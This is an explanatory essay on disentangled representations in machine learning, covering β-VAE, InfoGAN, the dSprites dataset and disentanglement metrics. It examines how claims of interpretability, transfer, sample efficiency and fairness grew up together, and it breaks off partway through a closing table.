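# How disentangled representations came to promise interpretability, transfer, sample efficiency and fairness together

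## What a disentangled representation is and how models were trained to learn one

A disentangled representation is a list of numbers describing an input, such as an image, in which each number responds to one property of what the input shows and little to the others. In an entangled representation, the numbers respond to mixtures of properties. Neural networks compute lists like these from their inputs and use them in their later computation. The numbers are called latents, and the properties that change from one example to another and help produce the data, such as an object's size, colour or position, are called factors of variation. Disentanglement grew into a research field during the 2010s, mostly in work on images, because researchers expected disentangled representations to be readable by people, to carry over to new tasks, to reduce the need for labelled examples and to make predictions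 fairer.

Disentanglement is loosely defined. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, asked that a latent be sensitive to one factor and "relatively invariant" to the rest, so disentanglement comes in degrees. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, noted that the field had no widely accepted formal definition. Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, still started from the lack of an accepted definition in a revision of April 2026, then proposed a probabilistic one, in which the distribution of generated data should split into independent one-dimensional pieces, with one latent controlling each.

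### Two codes for the same picture

If a small black picture has a white heart on it, four numbers determine the picture: how far across the heart sits, how far up, how large it is and how far it is turned. If these are 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 and 30 degrees, a disentangled code for the picture is (0.8, 0.2, 0.5, 30), perhaps in another order or on another scale. If the heart moves to the right, only the first number changes.

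Replacing the two positions with their sum and difference turns the code into (1.0, 0.6, 0.5, 30). The new code holds the same information, since half the sum of its first two numbers is 0.8 and half their difference is 0.2. But both numbers change when the heart moves right, and neither alone gives its horizontal position. This code is entangled with respect to the two positions. A trained network can produce a much more entangled code, mixing all the factors at once and in nonlinear ways.

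Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, gave a similar example for faces. Three latents, a, s and h, represent the direction a face points in, its skin brightness and its hair length. Rotating this space can turn the first latent into 0.75a + 0.25s + 0.61h and the other two into similar blends. A decoder can still rebuild the face exactly as well, but no single latent has a meaning that a person could name. Researchers call a code axis-aligned when each factor lies along a single latent rather than a mixture of them.

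Nothing in a picture of a heart shows that horizontal and vertical are the right directions for describing its position and that the two diagonals are the wrong ones. "Horizontal position" counts as a factor because the person who made the pictures used that coordinate to draw them. This problem recurs whenever someone trains a model without labels.

### Where the factors are supposed to come from

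The definition assumes that data arise in two steps, as Locatello and colleagues laid out. First, a process draws the factors z from some distribution P(z). Second, it produces the observation x from those factors, according to P(x|z). An image has thousands of pixels, but a much shorter list of meaningful variables is assumed to explain them. Learning a disentangled representation means reversing the second step by recovering z from x alone, with the factors still separate.

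Most work also assumes that the factors vary independently. Higgins and colleagues gave the example of a simulator that draws a small green apple. Because it sets size and colour separately, it can also draw a small red apple or a big green one. Higgins and colleagues also allowed for a second group of factors that depend on one another, and accepted that these could remain entangled in separate latents.

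Researchers wanted representations with independent parts before deep learning. Barlow (1989), in *Unsupervised Learning*, argued that representations with independent elements are valuable. Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, trained networks towards a "factorial code", an invertible code whose symbols are statistically independent. In his method, a predictor learns to predict each unit's output from all the other units, while the unit learns to make its output hard to predict.

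However, independence alone does not make a representation disentangled. Higgins and colleagues pointed out that classical methods such as principal component analysis (PCA) also aim for independent components, but that these generally do not correspond to the factors that produced the data. PCA finds the uncorrelated directions along which data vary most.

A disentangled representation also differs from an invariant one, although both let a classifier ignore irrelevant factors. A network that only has to tell hearts from squares benefits from becoming insensitive to position, and its features may no longer encode position after training. A disentangled code keeps position in a latent that the shape classifier can ignore. In *Representation Learning*, a survey that set much of the field's agenda, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) treated preserving information as the central difference,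 because whoever trains the features often does not know which factors a later task will need, and several tasks may need different ones. They therefore recommended separating as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as is practical. If the code had to shrink, they suggested first dropping the directions of variation least represented in the training data.

### The variational autoencoder and β

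The usual tool for learning latents without labels is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). It has two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an image x and returns a mean μ and a spread σ for each latent, so it describes the image with a set of bell curves rather than exact values. A random draw from these curves gives the latents z, which the decoder turns back into an image. Training adjusts both networks to make this image resemble x. It also pulls the bell curves towards a fixed distribution called the prior, usually a unit Gaussian, under which every latent has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of the others. For later tasks, people usually take the means as the representation and ignore the spreads.

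Higgins and her co-workers at Google DeepMind changed this recipe by a single number, β. Their model, the β-VAE, maximises

$$R-\beta K,\qquad R=\int q(z|x)\,\log p(x|z)\,dz,\qquad K=\int q(z|x)\,\log\frac{q(z|x)}{p(z)}\,dz$$

Here q(z|x) stands for the encoder's bell curves, p(x|z) for the decoder and p(z) for the unit Gaussian prior. The first term, R, measures reconstruction by how probable the original image is under the decoder, averaged over draws of z. The second, K, is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the bell curves for this image lie from the prior. With β = 1, the formula is the ordinary VAE objective.

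The KL term penalizes latents for carrying information about the image. For one latent it equals ½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1). This is zero when the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1 for every image, but then the latent is pure noise and gives the decoder no information. A latent with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 incurs a penalty of about 2.3 nats, or a little over 3 bits, which is then multiplied by β.

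Higgins and colleagues hypothesized that a heavier penalty on the information in the latents separates the factors because it forces the model to find the most efficient code for its images. If independent factors produced the images, an efficient code should describe each factor separately. The prior, in which all latents are independent, should also encourage this separation. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the work, linked this hypothesis to Barlow's proposal that the sensory brain reduces redundancy.

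Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, looked more closely at what the price does. They trained two models on pictures of a blurry blob whose only factors were its horizontal and vertical position. The ordinary VAE spread the two factors over four latents, and at some points a small step in one latent made the blob jump. With β = 150 the model used two latents, and small steps moved the blob smoothly. In another experiment they gave a simplified model the true factors of a moving, turning shape and slowly raised the amount of information it could pass on:

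| Information allowed | What the reconstructions got right |
|---|---|
| 3.1 nats | position only |
| 7.3 nats | position and size |
| 15.4 nats | position, size and shape |
| 23.8 nats | all of these and rotation |

The model encodes position first because an error of a few pixels in position ruins the whole reconstruction. Other factors can be encoded less precisely with less damage. The encoder has a separate spread for each latent and cannot correlate the noise between latents (its covariance matrix is "diagonal"), so it has to put two factors in different latents to give them different precision.

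Rolínek and colleagues proved that, without the restriction to a diagonal covariance, the VAE objective has the same value for an aligned code and a rotated one. Rotation leaves a unit Gaussian unchanged, so one can rotate the latents and undo the rotation in the decoder without changing either term of the objective. The independent prior, which was the original explanation, therefore cannot account for the alignment by itself. The diagonal covariance makes aligned codes score better, and the paper says this happens "by accident" because designers probably chose that covariance for computational convenience. Allen showed in a linear model that versions with and without the restriction fitted the data equally well, but the latents lined up with the data's independent components only in the restricted version. The separation thus depends on an inductive bias, an assumption built into the model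 that leads it to some solutions over others that fit equally well. A theorem by Locatello's group addresses how far that dependence holds in general.

A high β also tends to blur reconstructions, because fine detail takes information to transmit. Higgins and colleagues found that the sharpest reconstructions often came from entangled codes. Factors that change only a few pixels can disappear from the code entirely, which is in tension with the advice in Bengio's survey to discard as little information as possible. If β is raised too far, disentanglement falls too, because the latents can no longer carry all the information the factors require and the model entangles several factors again.

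The best value of β also varied widely between datasets. The paper used 4 for simple shapes, 5 for chairs, 20 for rendered faces and 250 for photographs of celebrities. To choose β, the researchers needed either some labels to compute a disentanglement score or a person to look at latent traversals, which are rows of generated images in which one latent varies while the others stay fixed. So although training used no labels, the choice of β could still depend on human knowledge of the factors.

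Several later methods kept the VAE but changed the penalty. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, for instance, penalise statistical dependence between latents directly, while DIP-VAE penalises the gap between the overall distribution of the latents and a prior in which they are independent.

### InfoGAN

A rival approach started from the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator turns random noise into images and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Nothing in this game obliges the generator to use its noise in an orderly way. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, therefore split the input into ordinary noise z and a small code c, and added a third network, Q, which has to recover c from the finished image. The objective is

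$$\min_{G,Q}\,\max_{D}\; V(D,G) - \lambda\, L_I(G,Q)$$

where V is the usual contest between generator G and discriminator D, λ is a weight, and L_I is a lower bound on the mutual information between code and image, that is, on how much the image reveals about the code. A generator that ignores c scores badly. On handwritten digits, the researchers supplied one code with ten values and two continuous ones. The ten-valued code came to select the digit, well enough to classify digits with 5% error once someone had matched its values to the numerals, and the continuous codes came to control slant and width. The number and type of codes were the researchers' choice, which already says something about the factors they expected to find.

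### dSprites and the use of toy data

Researchers can check whether a model has recovered the factors only if they know what the factors are. Nobody has a full list for photographs, so researchers generated images from factors they chose. The best known set is *dSprites*, which Matthey, Higgins and colleagues released in 2017, after the 2016 paper had already used the same kind of images. Each picture is 64 by 64 pixels and shows one white shape on a black background. There are three shapes (a square, an ellipse and a heart), 6 sizes, 40 angles, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical ones. Every combination occurs exactly once, for a total of 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. Its makers described it as a "unit test" of disentanglement, borrowing the programmers' term for a small check of one function.

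Higgins and colleagues reported that, on these shapes, a β-VAE with ten latents used one for horizontal position, one for vertical position, one for size and two for rotation, which behaved roughly like a sine and a cosine. In the ordinary VAE, all latents but one mixed at least two factors. They called the β-VAE's result good, "while not perfect". It is not quite one latent per factor, since rotation takes two and none of the five latents they listed represents shape.

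Most disentanglement scores compare latents with true factor values, which makes synthetic datasets necessary, as the *Review of Disentanglement Approaches for Medical Applications* (2022) noted. Because these datasets include every combination of factor values, an experimenter can also hold one factor fixed, vary the others and see which latents change. By 2019 dSprites was the most common choice for quantitative work, according to *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019). Variants with coloured shapes or noisy backgrounds followed, as did 3DShapes, a set of 480,000 colour images with six known factors. The experiments in *Disentanglement in Difference* (2025) still used dSprites and 3DShapes.

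But toy data of this kind also satisfy the field's assumptions by construction. The factors are few and independent, there is no noise, and dSprites was designed with small steps between neighbouring values. When Higgins and colleagues sampled the factor values more sparsely in their 2016 experiments, so that neighbouring images differed more, the same model disentangled the factors less well, and further tuning did not remove the effect.

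## How the four promises came to be made together

Between 2012 and 2018, researchers gradually added to the case for disentangling. They first argued that separate factors would make later learning easier, whatever the task. By 2016 they were also calling the latents interpretable. They added fairness last, and only as a possible benefit to test.

### Easier learning, whatever the task

Bengio and colleagues began their 2012 review by pointing out that much of the work in applying machine learning went into designing features by hand. They wanted algorithms that could find good features themselves, so that people could build new applications faster. They judged a representation largely by how well it worked as input to a classifier or other predictor.

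In their section on disentangling, they described an image as the product of light sources, object shapes and surface materials. A classifier has to cope with all the ways these combine, such as a shadow on an object that looks like an edge where there is none. They argued that if a network separated these factors, its representation should be much more robust to such variation. They also argued for keeping every factor, because nobody knows which ones later tasks will need. In a video of people, for instance, identity, action and pose relative to the camera all vary, and a later task might need any of them.

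The review also makes the promises about transfer and labelled data. It hypothesizes that learned representations transfer well because they capture underlying factors and each task depends on a subset of these, so learning one task helps with another that shares a factor. It also assumes that what a learner finds out about one factor mostly holds in many configurations of the others. Once a network has done the hard work of disentangling its input, the review argues, it should need "much less data" to model the relations between high-level concepts.

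The review's evidence for the transfer hypothesis included two competitions in 2011, both won by teams using unsupervised representation learning. Those results favour learned features over the other teams' entries, but they don't show that disentanglement was the reason. The winning methods included denoising and contractive autoencoders and a form of sparse coding, all of which had other properties that could have helped. The review also reported that unsupervised pre-training had added little or nothing to ordinary supervised learning when labelled datasets were very large and training was long enough. Any saving in labels would therefore matter mainly where labels are scarce.

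In making this case, Bengio and colleagues did not promise that people would be able to read the features. They often used the word "interpretation", but for ways of understanding a model, as in the probabilistic interpretation of PCA. They came closest in their conclusion, where they called the clear meaning of latent variables a major appeal of probabilistic models. The benefit they named there was for the algorithm's designer, who can treat modelling, inference and learning as separate problems. They used the word "fair" when calling for fair comparisons between predictors.

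Bengio (2013), in *Deep Learning of Representations*, made the same case more boldly. He wrote that disentangling the factors is almost like "pre-solving any possible task" relevant to the data. He reasoned that in a good representation, a simple transformation, such as a weighted sum of a few latents, should be enough to predict each factor. If a new task depends on one or two factors, the learner only has to find the few latents that encode them, which it can do quickly.

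He also expected two gains that later lists mostly left out. A learner could take in new information by changing only the relevant parts of the model. And a program that draws samples from a model could jump between very different images by changing one high-level variable, such as whether a face has glasses. Making the same change directly in the image requires changing many distant pixels together.

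As evidence that disentangling would help, Bengio cited an artificial task from a paper he had written with Gulcehre. Deep supervised networks and every other general-purpose method they tried failed at it, but a network could learn the task when given a completely disentangled representation as input. Unsupervised pre-training on the raw images did not produce enough disentangling to solve it. However, as Bengio described the experiment, it compared the disentangled representation with raw images. An equally compact but entangled representation might have helped too, in which case disentangling would not explain the improvement.

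Bengio qualified the phrase "any possible task" in the same paper. He noted that many of the factors that explain the input may dominate those that a particular task depends on. It can therefore help to include some of the task's labels when training the representation, which means that such a task has not been pre-solved. He also valued "anonymous" latents, which nobody had tied to human-interpretable concepts in advance, because they let a machine discover structure that no one had specified.

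### Where "interpretable" came in

A graphics program turns a description of a scene, such as the angle of a head and the direction of the light, into a picture. An inverse graphics network recovers the description from the picture. Kulkarni and co-workers built one in 2015, the *Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network* (DC-IGN). Chen and colleagues described it as an extension of an earlier technique, in which researchers hold part of the latents fixed across images they know to differ in only one factor. Chen and colleagues called the resulting codes "highly interpretable".

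With this kind of training, people decide beforehand what the latents will mean. A latent represents lighting because someone grouped images that differ only in lighting. The latents are readable because of this supervision, so their readability is little evidence about whether a network would find the same factors without it.

InfoGAN (2016) used no such groups. Chen and colleagues put "interpretable" in its title and used the word alongside "meaningful" and "semantic", without defining it. They reported in the abstract that its interpretable representations were competitive with those of supervised methods. A recognizable latent was useful evidence for that comparison, because if changing it turned a face or moved the light, the model had learned without labels a factor that people had to label for supervised methods.

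In their introduction, however, they argued from usefulness, much as in Bengio's review. They wrote that unsupervised learning is ill-posed because nobody knows the relevant tasks during training, and that a disentangled representation should help with those tasks. Their examples were classification, regression, learning a policy in reinforcement learning (where a program learns to act by trial and error), and visualization, the only one that obviously involves a person looking at the result.

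The experiments mostly tested the title's claim of interpretability, using latent traversals to see whether each code changed the images in a single meaningful way. On rendered faces, the researchers found codes for pose, elevation and lighting, as DC-IGN had, and another that smoothly changed a face from wide to narrow, a variation nobody had labelled. On chairs, they found codes for rotation and width. They also varied the digit codes over twice the range used in training and still got sensible digits. Apart from classifying digits with the ten-valued code, the experiments did not use the codes for any of the downstream tasks in the introduction.

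### The β-VAE paper before and after

Higgins and colleagues wrote two versions of the β-VAE paper, and their argument changed between them. The earlier version, from June 2016, never uses the word "interpretable". Its abstract offers "zero-shot inference", meaning that a model can handle unfamiliar cases by recombining factors it has already learned, and an intuitive understanding of "objectness". The abstract of the 2017 conference version begins "Learning an interpretable factorised representation".

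The tests also changed between the two papers. In 2016 the researchers tested their model on combinations of factors held out of training and on shapes it had never seen, and they listed this among their main contributions. The main text of the 2017 paper includes neither test. It compares the model with InfoGAN and DC-IGN instead, whereas the 2016 experiments used simpler baselines such as PCA and an ordinary VAE. The change in baselines may explain the new word "interpretable", since Chen and colleagues had described both InfoGAN and DC-IGN as producing interpretable codes.

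Both versions draw on *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) by Lake and co-authors, but the 2017 version attributes to that article an idea that Higgins and colleagues had first presented as their own extension of it. In the June version, they report that Lake and co-authors recommend giving deep networks "start-up" abilities, such as an intuitive grasp of physics, to help with problems like knowledge transfer. Higgins and colleagues then add their own belief that learning basic visual concepts through disentangled factors would be a step towards machines that learn and think like people. In the 2017 version, they credit Lake and co-authors with the view that disentangled representations could improve AI where humans still do better, such as in transfer with faster learning, zero-shot inference and novelty detection.

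The conclusion changed in a similar way. In 2016, Higgins and colleagues called the ability to reason about unseen objects important for an AI that understands the world as humans do. In 2017, they said this about learning an interpretable factorised representation instead. They ended both papers with almost the same sentence, saying they believed that pre-training with their method would bring significant improvements in "transfer or fast learning".

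The 2017 paper gives little support for the new word. Higgins and colleagues assumed that the factors in their simulated data are interpretable, which is reasonable for size or colour. They argued that if separate latents encode these factors, even a very simple classifier will work well on those latents, "hence providing interpretability", and they built their disentanglement score around such a classifier. A simple classifier is easier to inspect than a complicated one, but its success doesn't show that a person can tell what a latent stands for. In both versions, the researchers also concede that nothing guarantees latents will match factors that people find intuitive, although they found such matches very common in practice.

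In 2017 they also cited Ridgeway's 2016 survey of methods for learning factorial representations. They used it and Bengio's review to support the claim that disentangled representations can be useful for many tasks and domains, but cited neither for interpretability.

### The list as it stood in 2018

The list of promised benefits had grown long by the time of Locatello and colleagues' large study. They wrote that, according to a recent line of work, a disentangled representation should contain all the information in the input in a "compact and interpretable structure", independently of the task. It should be useful for supervised and semi-supervised learning, transfer and learning from few examples. It should also let people remove the influence of nuisance factors, intervene on single factors and answer counterfactual questions, such as how an image would look if one factor were different.

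The citations behind the list vary in how well they support it. For the sentence about information and interpretability, Locatello and colleagues cited Bengio's review, Kulkarni's network and InfoGAN. The review recommends keeping as much information as possible but doesn't discuss whether people can read the result. InfoGAN supports "interpretable" but is a poor source for "all the information", because its code was a small part of the generator's input and ordinary noise supplied the rest. Kulkarni's network, as Chen and colleagues described it, supports interpretability for latents whose meaning people had fixed through supervision. None of the three fully supports the sentence, and a reader could easily conclude from the citations that the review had promised readability.

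For the benefits in transfer and in learning from few examples, they cited the review again, along with works by Schölkopf, Peters and their co-authors. The citation fits here because the review does make both arguments, though as hypotheses. The introduction cites the review five times in its first three paragraphs, each time for a different statement.

Fairness is missing from this list. Locatello and colleagues mentioned fairness and interpretability after their experiments, as kinds of usefulness they had not examined. In their conclusion, they recommended both as promising places to look for concrete benefits.

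| Text | Year | Benefits asserted | Benefits tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | 2012–13 | robustness, transfer, learning from less data, use in tasks not yet known | none of its own; cites competition wins by learned representations in general |
| Bengio | 2013 | quick learning of new tasks, easier updating, easier sampling | none of its own; cites one artificial task that a disentangled input made feasible |
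| Chen and colleagues | 2016 | interpretability, help with relevant but unknown tasks | interpretability, by the researchers' own inspection of images; digit classification |
| Higgins and colleagues | June 2016 | transfer, fast learning, zero-shot inference | held-out combinations of factors, new shapes |
| Higgins and colleagues | 2017 | interpretability, transfer, fast learning, zero-shot inference | traversals and a disentanglement score; no transfer test in the main text |
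| Locatello and colleagues | 2018–19 | reports others' claims of interpretability, transfer, learning from few examples, removal of nuisance factors, interventions | accuracy and sample efficiency when predicting the factors |

The June 2016 paper is the only one here whose researchers tested generalization to combinations and shapes missing from training, and they made no claim about interpretability in it. When they later added that claim, they left those tests out of the main text.

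### Why one representation might do all of this

There is a good argument for expecting these benefits together, although none of the texts sets it out in full. Its premise is that a few factors produce the data and can change separately. People notice and name things that change separately, then use the names to set tasks, such as finding the red apples or judging how far away a car is. If a network recovers the same factors, its latents will match both the names and the tasks, so all the benefits will have a common cause in the structure of the world.

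Bengio and colleagues described an early version of this idea in 2012. Among their general assumptions about data, they suggested that different classes of objects occupy separate regions, with few examples in between. They thought this fitted the idea that humans named categories because of this statistical structure, which human brains discovered and culture passed on. They added that machine learning tasks often involve predicting these categories.

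The white heart whose code was (0.8, 0.2, 0.5, 30) shows how the promises would follow. Suppose a learner has to tell whether the heart is in the right half of the picture. With the disentangled code, it needs only one rule, that the first number is greater than 0.5. With the code that stores the sum and difference of the two positions, it has to learn that those two numbers must add up to more than 1. That is still easy, but if a code mixes ten factors nonlinearly, the rule is harder to learn and may take many more examples. The rule for the disentangled code also carries over to hearts of a size that never occurred in training, because it does not use size. A person can label the first number "horizontal position". And if the data described people and only one latent carried their sex, a predictor could leave that latent out.

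So it was reasonable to hope for the four benefits together. But the argument relies on several assumptions holding at once, and most of them hold in dSprites because the dataset was built from factors that people already have names for. In other datasets, the factors that a model finds can differ from the concepts that people use.

An experiment in the June 2016 paper shows this, though Higgins and colleagues ran it to find out whether a model would learn hidden factors or visible parts. They trained the model on pictures of an "amoeba" with four arms in two pairs. Each pair had one hidden factor that set the length of both arms. The model learned the two factors rather than the four arms, using one latent for each pair and a third to switch between two halves of one factor's range. By the statistical definition this was a success. But most people would probably describe such a picture in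 terms of arms, and no single latent gives the length of just one arm.

In a similar case from the 2017 paper, Higgins and colleagues reported that a β-VAE trained on celebrity photographs learned a latent that changes an elderly man into a younger woman. This latent is easy to describe, but it combines age and sex, which people name separately and many tasks would need separately. Perhaps the two are correlated in celebrity photographs, so a single latent encodes them efficiently. Combining them would be a problem for anyone hoping to remove one sensitive attribute from a prediction while keeping the other.

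### Whether useful tasks follow the factors

The weakest premise is the one about tasks. Chen and colleagues gave a counterexample in the same paragraph in which they argued for disentangled representations. The task is to tell whether the number of red pixels in an image is even or odd. If one red pixel in a picture of a person turns blue, the answer flips, but the person's expression, hairstyle and identity stay the same. A code that describes these attributes perfectly is therefore no help, while a network that had kept every pixel would at least have the necessary information.

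Chen and colleagues called this task "unnatural" and claimed a benefit only for natural tasks that require knowledge of the data's salient attributes. This makes the claim easier to defend but much less informative, because a representation of the salient attributes will obviously help with tasks that require them. Learning more from the claim requires an independent way to tell which tasks are natural, and they did not offer one. They accepted that a useful unsupervised algorithm therefore has to "correctly guess" the likely tasks without seeing them.

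Chen and colleagues' example implies that choosing factors means guessing the tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the review's advice to disentangle as many factors as possible. The two positions are compatible only if a representation keeps nearly everything, which the models of the time didn't do. In particular, a high β tends to remove factors that change only a few pixels.

More ordinary tasks can have the same problem as predicting the parity of red pixels. In a medical scan, a tiny spot may matter most, while the patient's size and position account for most of the variation. Bengio's warning that some factors may dominate the ones a task needs applies here.

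A task can also depend on a combination of factors, such as whether the heart lies above or below the diagonal from the bottom left of the picture to the top right. The answer depends on whether its horizontal or vertical position is larger. The sum-and-difference code is more convenient here because the sign of the difference gives the answer, while a user of the disentangled code has to combine two numbers. Neither code is best for every task. The disentangled code has the advantage when people state the task in terms of the factors it separates. People may well do this most of the time, but a disentanglement score doesn't measure this, so finding out how often they do requires studying the tasks themselves.

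### Synonyms, effects or separate hopes

Whether researchers conflated the four goals depends on how they meant the promises to be related. The texts can be read in at least three ways, and conflating the goals would be a different mistake under each.

"Disentangled" and "interpretable" could be two names for one property. Chen and colleagues came close to treating them that way when they judged both from the same rows of generated images, as did Higgins and colleagues in 2017, when they described their score as measuring both independence and interpretability. If the two words mean the same thing, a high score already proves that the latents are interpretable. But it would be a mistake to measure how well latents match a simulator's variables and then report that people can understand them. It makes little sense to treat the other promises as synonyms for disentanglement. Sample efficiency,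 for example, depends on how many labelled examples a particular learner needs, so it can't be a property of the code alone.

Alternatively, the benefits could be several effects of one cause. Bengio's explanation of why separate factors should speed up learning has this form, as does the common-cause argument above. Each effect must then be measured separately. Models that disentangle better should also do better on the promised benefits, at least when their representations are equally informative. A representation that scored very well on disentanglement but did not reduce the number of labels needed would count against the claim. Conflation here would mean treating evidence for one effect as evidence for another, or crediting disentanglement with something that a different feature of the model achieved. Other researchers had used β-VAE and similar methods successfully on a variety of tasks,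 for example, but it was not clear to Locatello and colleagues that disentanglement was the reason.

The promises could also be separate hopes that happened to appear in the same paragraph. The introduction to the 2018–19 study looks most like this, because it cites different works for different benefits. Readability would then depend on who is reading, transfer on what changes between training and use, and fairness on which attributes are sensitive and how they relate to the rest of the data. If one hope fails, the others may still come true. The mistake would then be the milder one of letting a good argument for one benefit make the next look better supported than it is.

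Individual papers treat some of the promises as part of the definition of disentanglement and others as its effects. In 2017 Higgins and colleagues treated interpretability almost as part of the definition when they introduced their score, but in their last sentence they predicted improvements in transfer and fast learning. That prediction was easier to prove wrong, because researchers could test it by training a new learner on the representation.

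## How interpretability was measured, and whether people were asked

Higgins and colleagues wrote that the 2017 disentanglement score captures interpretability "due to the use of a simple classifier". This gave the field a way to measure interpretability without asking people to interpret anything, and some later researchers used it that way. *A Deep Neural Network Based Reverse Radio Spectrogram Search Algorithm* (2023), for example, reports scores of 0.88 for a β-VAE and 0.81 for an ordinary autoencoder on radio signals, and treats disentangled features as a sign of interpretability.

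### The β-VAE metric step by step

The metric needs a simulator that can draw a picture from any chosen factor values. It works as follows:

1. Choose one factor at random, say size.
2. Draw two sets of factor values that share the same size and differ at random in everything else, and render both as pictures.
3. Run both pictures through the encoder. For each latent, take the absolute difference between its mean for one picture and its mean for the other.
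4. Repeat this for many pairs, always with size as the shared factor, and average the differences. The result is a list with one number per latent.
5. Make many such lists, each for a randomly chosen factor, and train a linear classifier to name the shared factor from the list. Its accuracy on new lists is the score.

If one latent encodes only size, it hardly changes between two pictures of objects of the same size. Its average difference is close to zero, while the other latents show larger ones, and the classifier learns to predict "size" when that latent's value is small. Higgins and colleagues used a linear classifier so that it could not untangle the factors by itself. When Locatello and colleagues rebuilt the metric for their own study, they averaged over 64 pairs and trained the classifier on 10,000 lists of these averages.

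The middle column below shows the scores Higgins and colleagues reported on the dSprites shapes. The right-hand column comes from another test, in the paper's appendix, in which a linear classifier had to predict each factor's actual value from the latents. Independent component analysis (ICA) is a classical method for finding statistically independent components.

| Representation | β-VAE metric | Accuracy at predicting factor values |
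|---|---|---|
| True factor values | 100% | not reported |
| DC-IGN | 99.3% | 40.03% |
| β-VAE (β = 4) | 99.23% | 43.04% |
| PCA | 84.9% | 41.25% |
| InfoGAN | 73.5% | 28.60% |
| Ordinary VAE | 61.58% | 21.77% |
| Raw pixels | 45.75% | not reported |
| Untrained VAE | 44.14% | 20.39% |
| ICA | 42.03% | 30.54% |

The classifier in the metric chose among only four factors, excluding shape, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. The researchers also trained ten copies of each model, scored each copy three times and discarded the lower half of the thirty scores to exclude failed training runs. The 99.23% score therefore describes the better half of the results on those four factors.

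PCA's score is a problem for the claim about interpretability. Higgins and colleagues had warned that representations learned by such methods "may lack interpretability", yet PCA scored well above both the ordinary VAE and InfoGAN. Perhaps its components were more readable on these simple shapes than the researchers expected, but latents that mix factors can also score well on this metric, as a small calculation below shows.

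The methods rank differently in the right-hand column. PCA trails the β-VAE by 14 points on the metric but by less than 2 points at predicting factor values, and it predicts position better. Higgins and colleagues noted that this test doesn't measure disentanglement directly, though they expected a disentangled representation to make the task trivial. With accuracy at 43%, the task was evidently not trivial, although picking the exact position from 32 neighbouring ones is hard for a linear classifier.

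Fil, Mesinovic and colleagues (2021), in *β-VAE Reproducibility*, tried to repeat the result. With the original type of network and the same four factors, a β-VAE and PCA both averaged 89%, though the β-VAE's scores had a standard deviation of almost 16 points. When they added shape, the β-VAE's average dropped to about 75%. A convolutional network, which is better suited to images, often came close to 100% on four factors and reached about 90% on five. But when the researchers looked at latent traversals from models with almost perfect scores, they judged that generally only two of five latents had been learned well, and that even those might be entangled. The score and human judgment disagreed here, although the judgment came from the researchers' own inspection of the pictures rather than a study with participants.

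Fil and colleagues also pointed to a loophole that Kim and Mnih had found in 2018. A model can get 100% when it has disentangled all but one of the factors. Suppose separate latents encode size and the two positions, and no latent encodes rotation. When rotation is the shared factor, no latent has a small average difference, and the classifier can learn that this pattern means rotation. It then predicts rotation correctly although the code contains no information about it.

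### Other scores

Kim and Mnih's own score was meant to close this loophole, and several other groups proposed alternatives. Locatello and colleagues describe five of them:

| Score | What it computes |
|---|---|
| FactorVAE | Keeps one factor fixed in a batch of pictures, finds the latent that varies least compared with its usual variance, and checks how well the identity of that latent reveals the fixed factor |
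| MIG (mutual information gap) | For each factor, how much more information the most informative latent carries about it than the runner-up, as a share of the factor's entropy |
| DCI Disentanglement | Trains predictors of the factors and measures how strongly each latent's importance is concentrated on a single factor |
| SAP (separated attribute predictability) | For each factor, how much better the best single latent predicts it than the second-best one |
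| Modularity | How close each latent comes to carrying information about only one factor |

These scores reflect different ideas of a good code. Modularity does not penalize the β-VAE for using two latents to encode rotation, because each latent depends on a single factor. MIG and SAP are low for rotation, because the two latents are about equally informative about it. Only an empirical study can show which result fits a person's experience of using the two latents.

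People influence all these scores only by choosing the simulator's variables beforehand.

### Two codes that are equally easy to predict from

Let a and b be two independent factors, each with a standard normal distribution. One code simply stores (a, b). Another stores

$$u = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both u and v have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is half of Var(a) − Var(b), which is 0, and because they are jointly normal, this makes them independent. The two codes therefore have the same distribution, so nobody could tell them apart from a list of latent values alone. A linear predictor also recovers the factors perfectly from either code, since a = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2.

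When the β-VAE metric is applied to pairs that share a while b varies freely, the difference in the first latent of the code (a, b) is always 0. The difference in the second is between two independent draws of b, so it is normal with variance 2, and its average absolute size is 2/√π, or about 1.13. If the pairs share b instead, these two averages swap, so the classifier always identifies the shared factor.

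With the code (u, v), a pair that shares a has differences of (b₁ − b₂)/√2 in u and −(b₁ − b₂)/√2 in v. Their absolute values are equal and average √(2/π), about 0.80. A pair that shares b has differences of (a₁ − a₂)/√2 in both latents, with the same average absolute value. The classifier receives the same kind of list whichever factor is fixed, so no classifier can do better than the 50% expected by chance.

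This shows that a code can be easy to predict from without being readable one latent at a time. With the mixed code, a classifier can decide whether a is positive using the rule u + v > 0, which is as linear as the rule for the other code and as unaffected by changes in b. (How many examples a learner needs to find the rule is a separate matter.) Higgins and colleagues called disentangled codes interpretable because they allow robust classification with a simple classifier, but so does the code that fails their metric. The metric separates the two codes because it takes the absolute difference in each latent, which removes the signs, and in the mixed code only the signs reveal which factor stayed fixed.

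The example also shows how lenient the metric can be. Consider a less thorough mixture, with u = 0.87a + 0.5b and v = 0.5a − 0.87b. When a is fixed, the average differences are about 0.56 for u and 0.98 for v. When b is fixed they are the other way round. A classifier that checks which number is smaller never makes a mistake, so this code gets 100% even though both latents mix both factors. SAP, computed as a gap in explained variance (R²), falls more gradually:

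| Code | Can a linear predictor recover a and b? | β-VAE metric | SAP |
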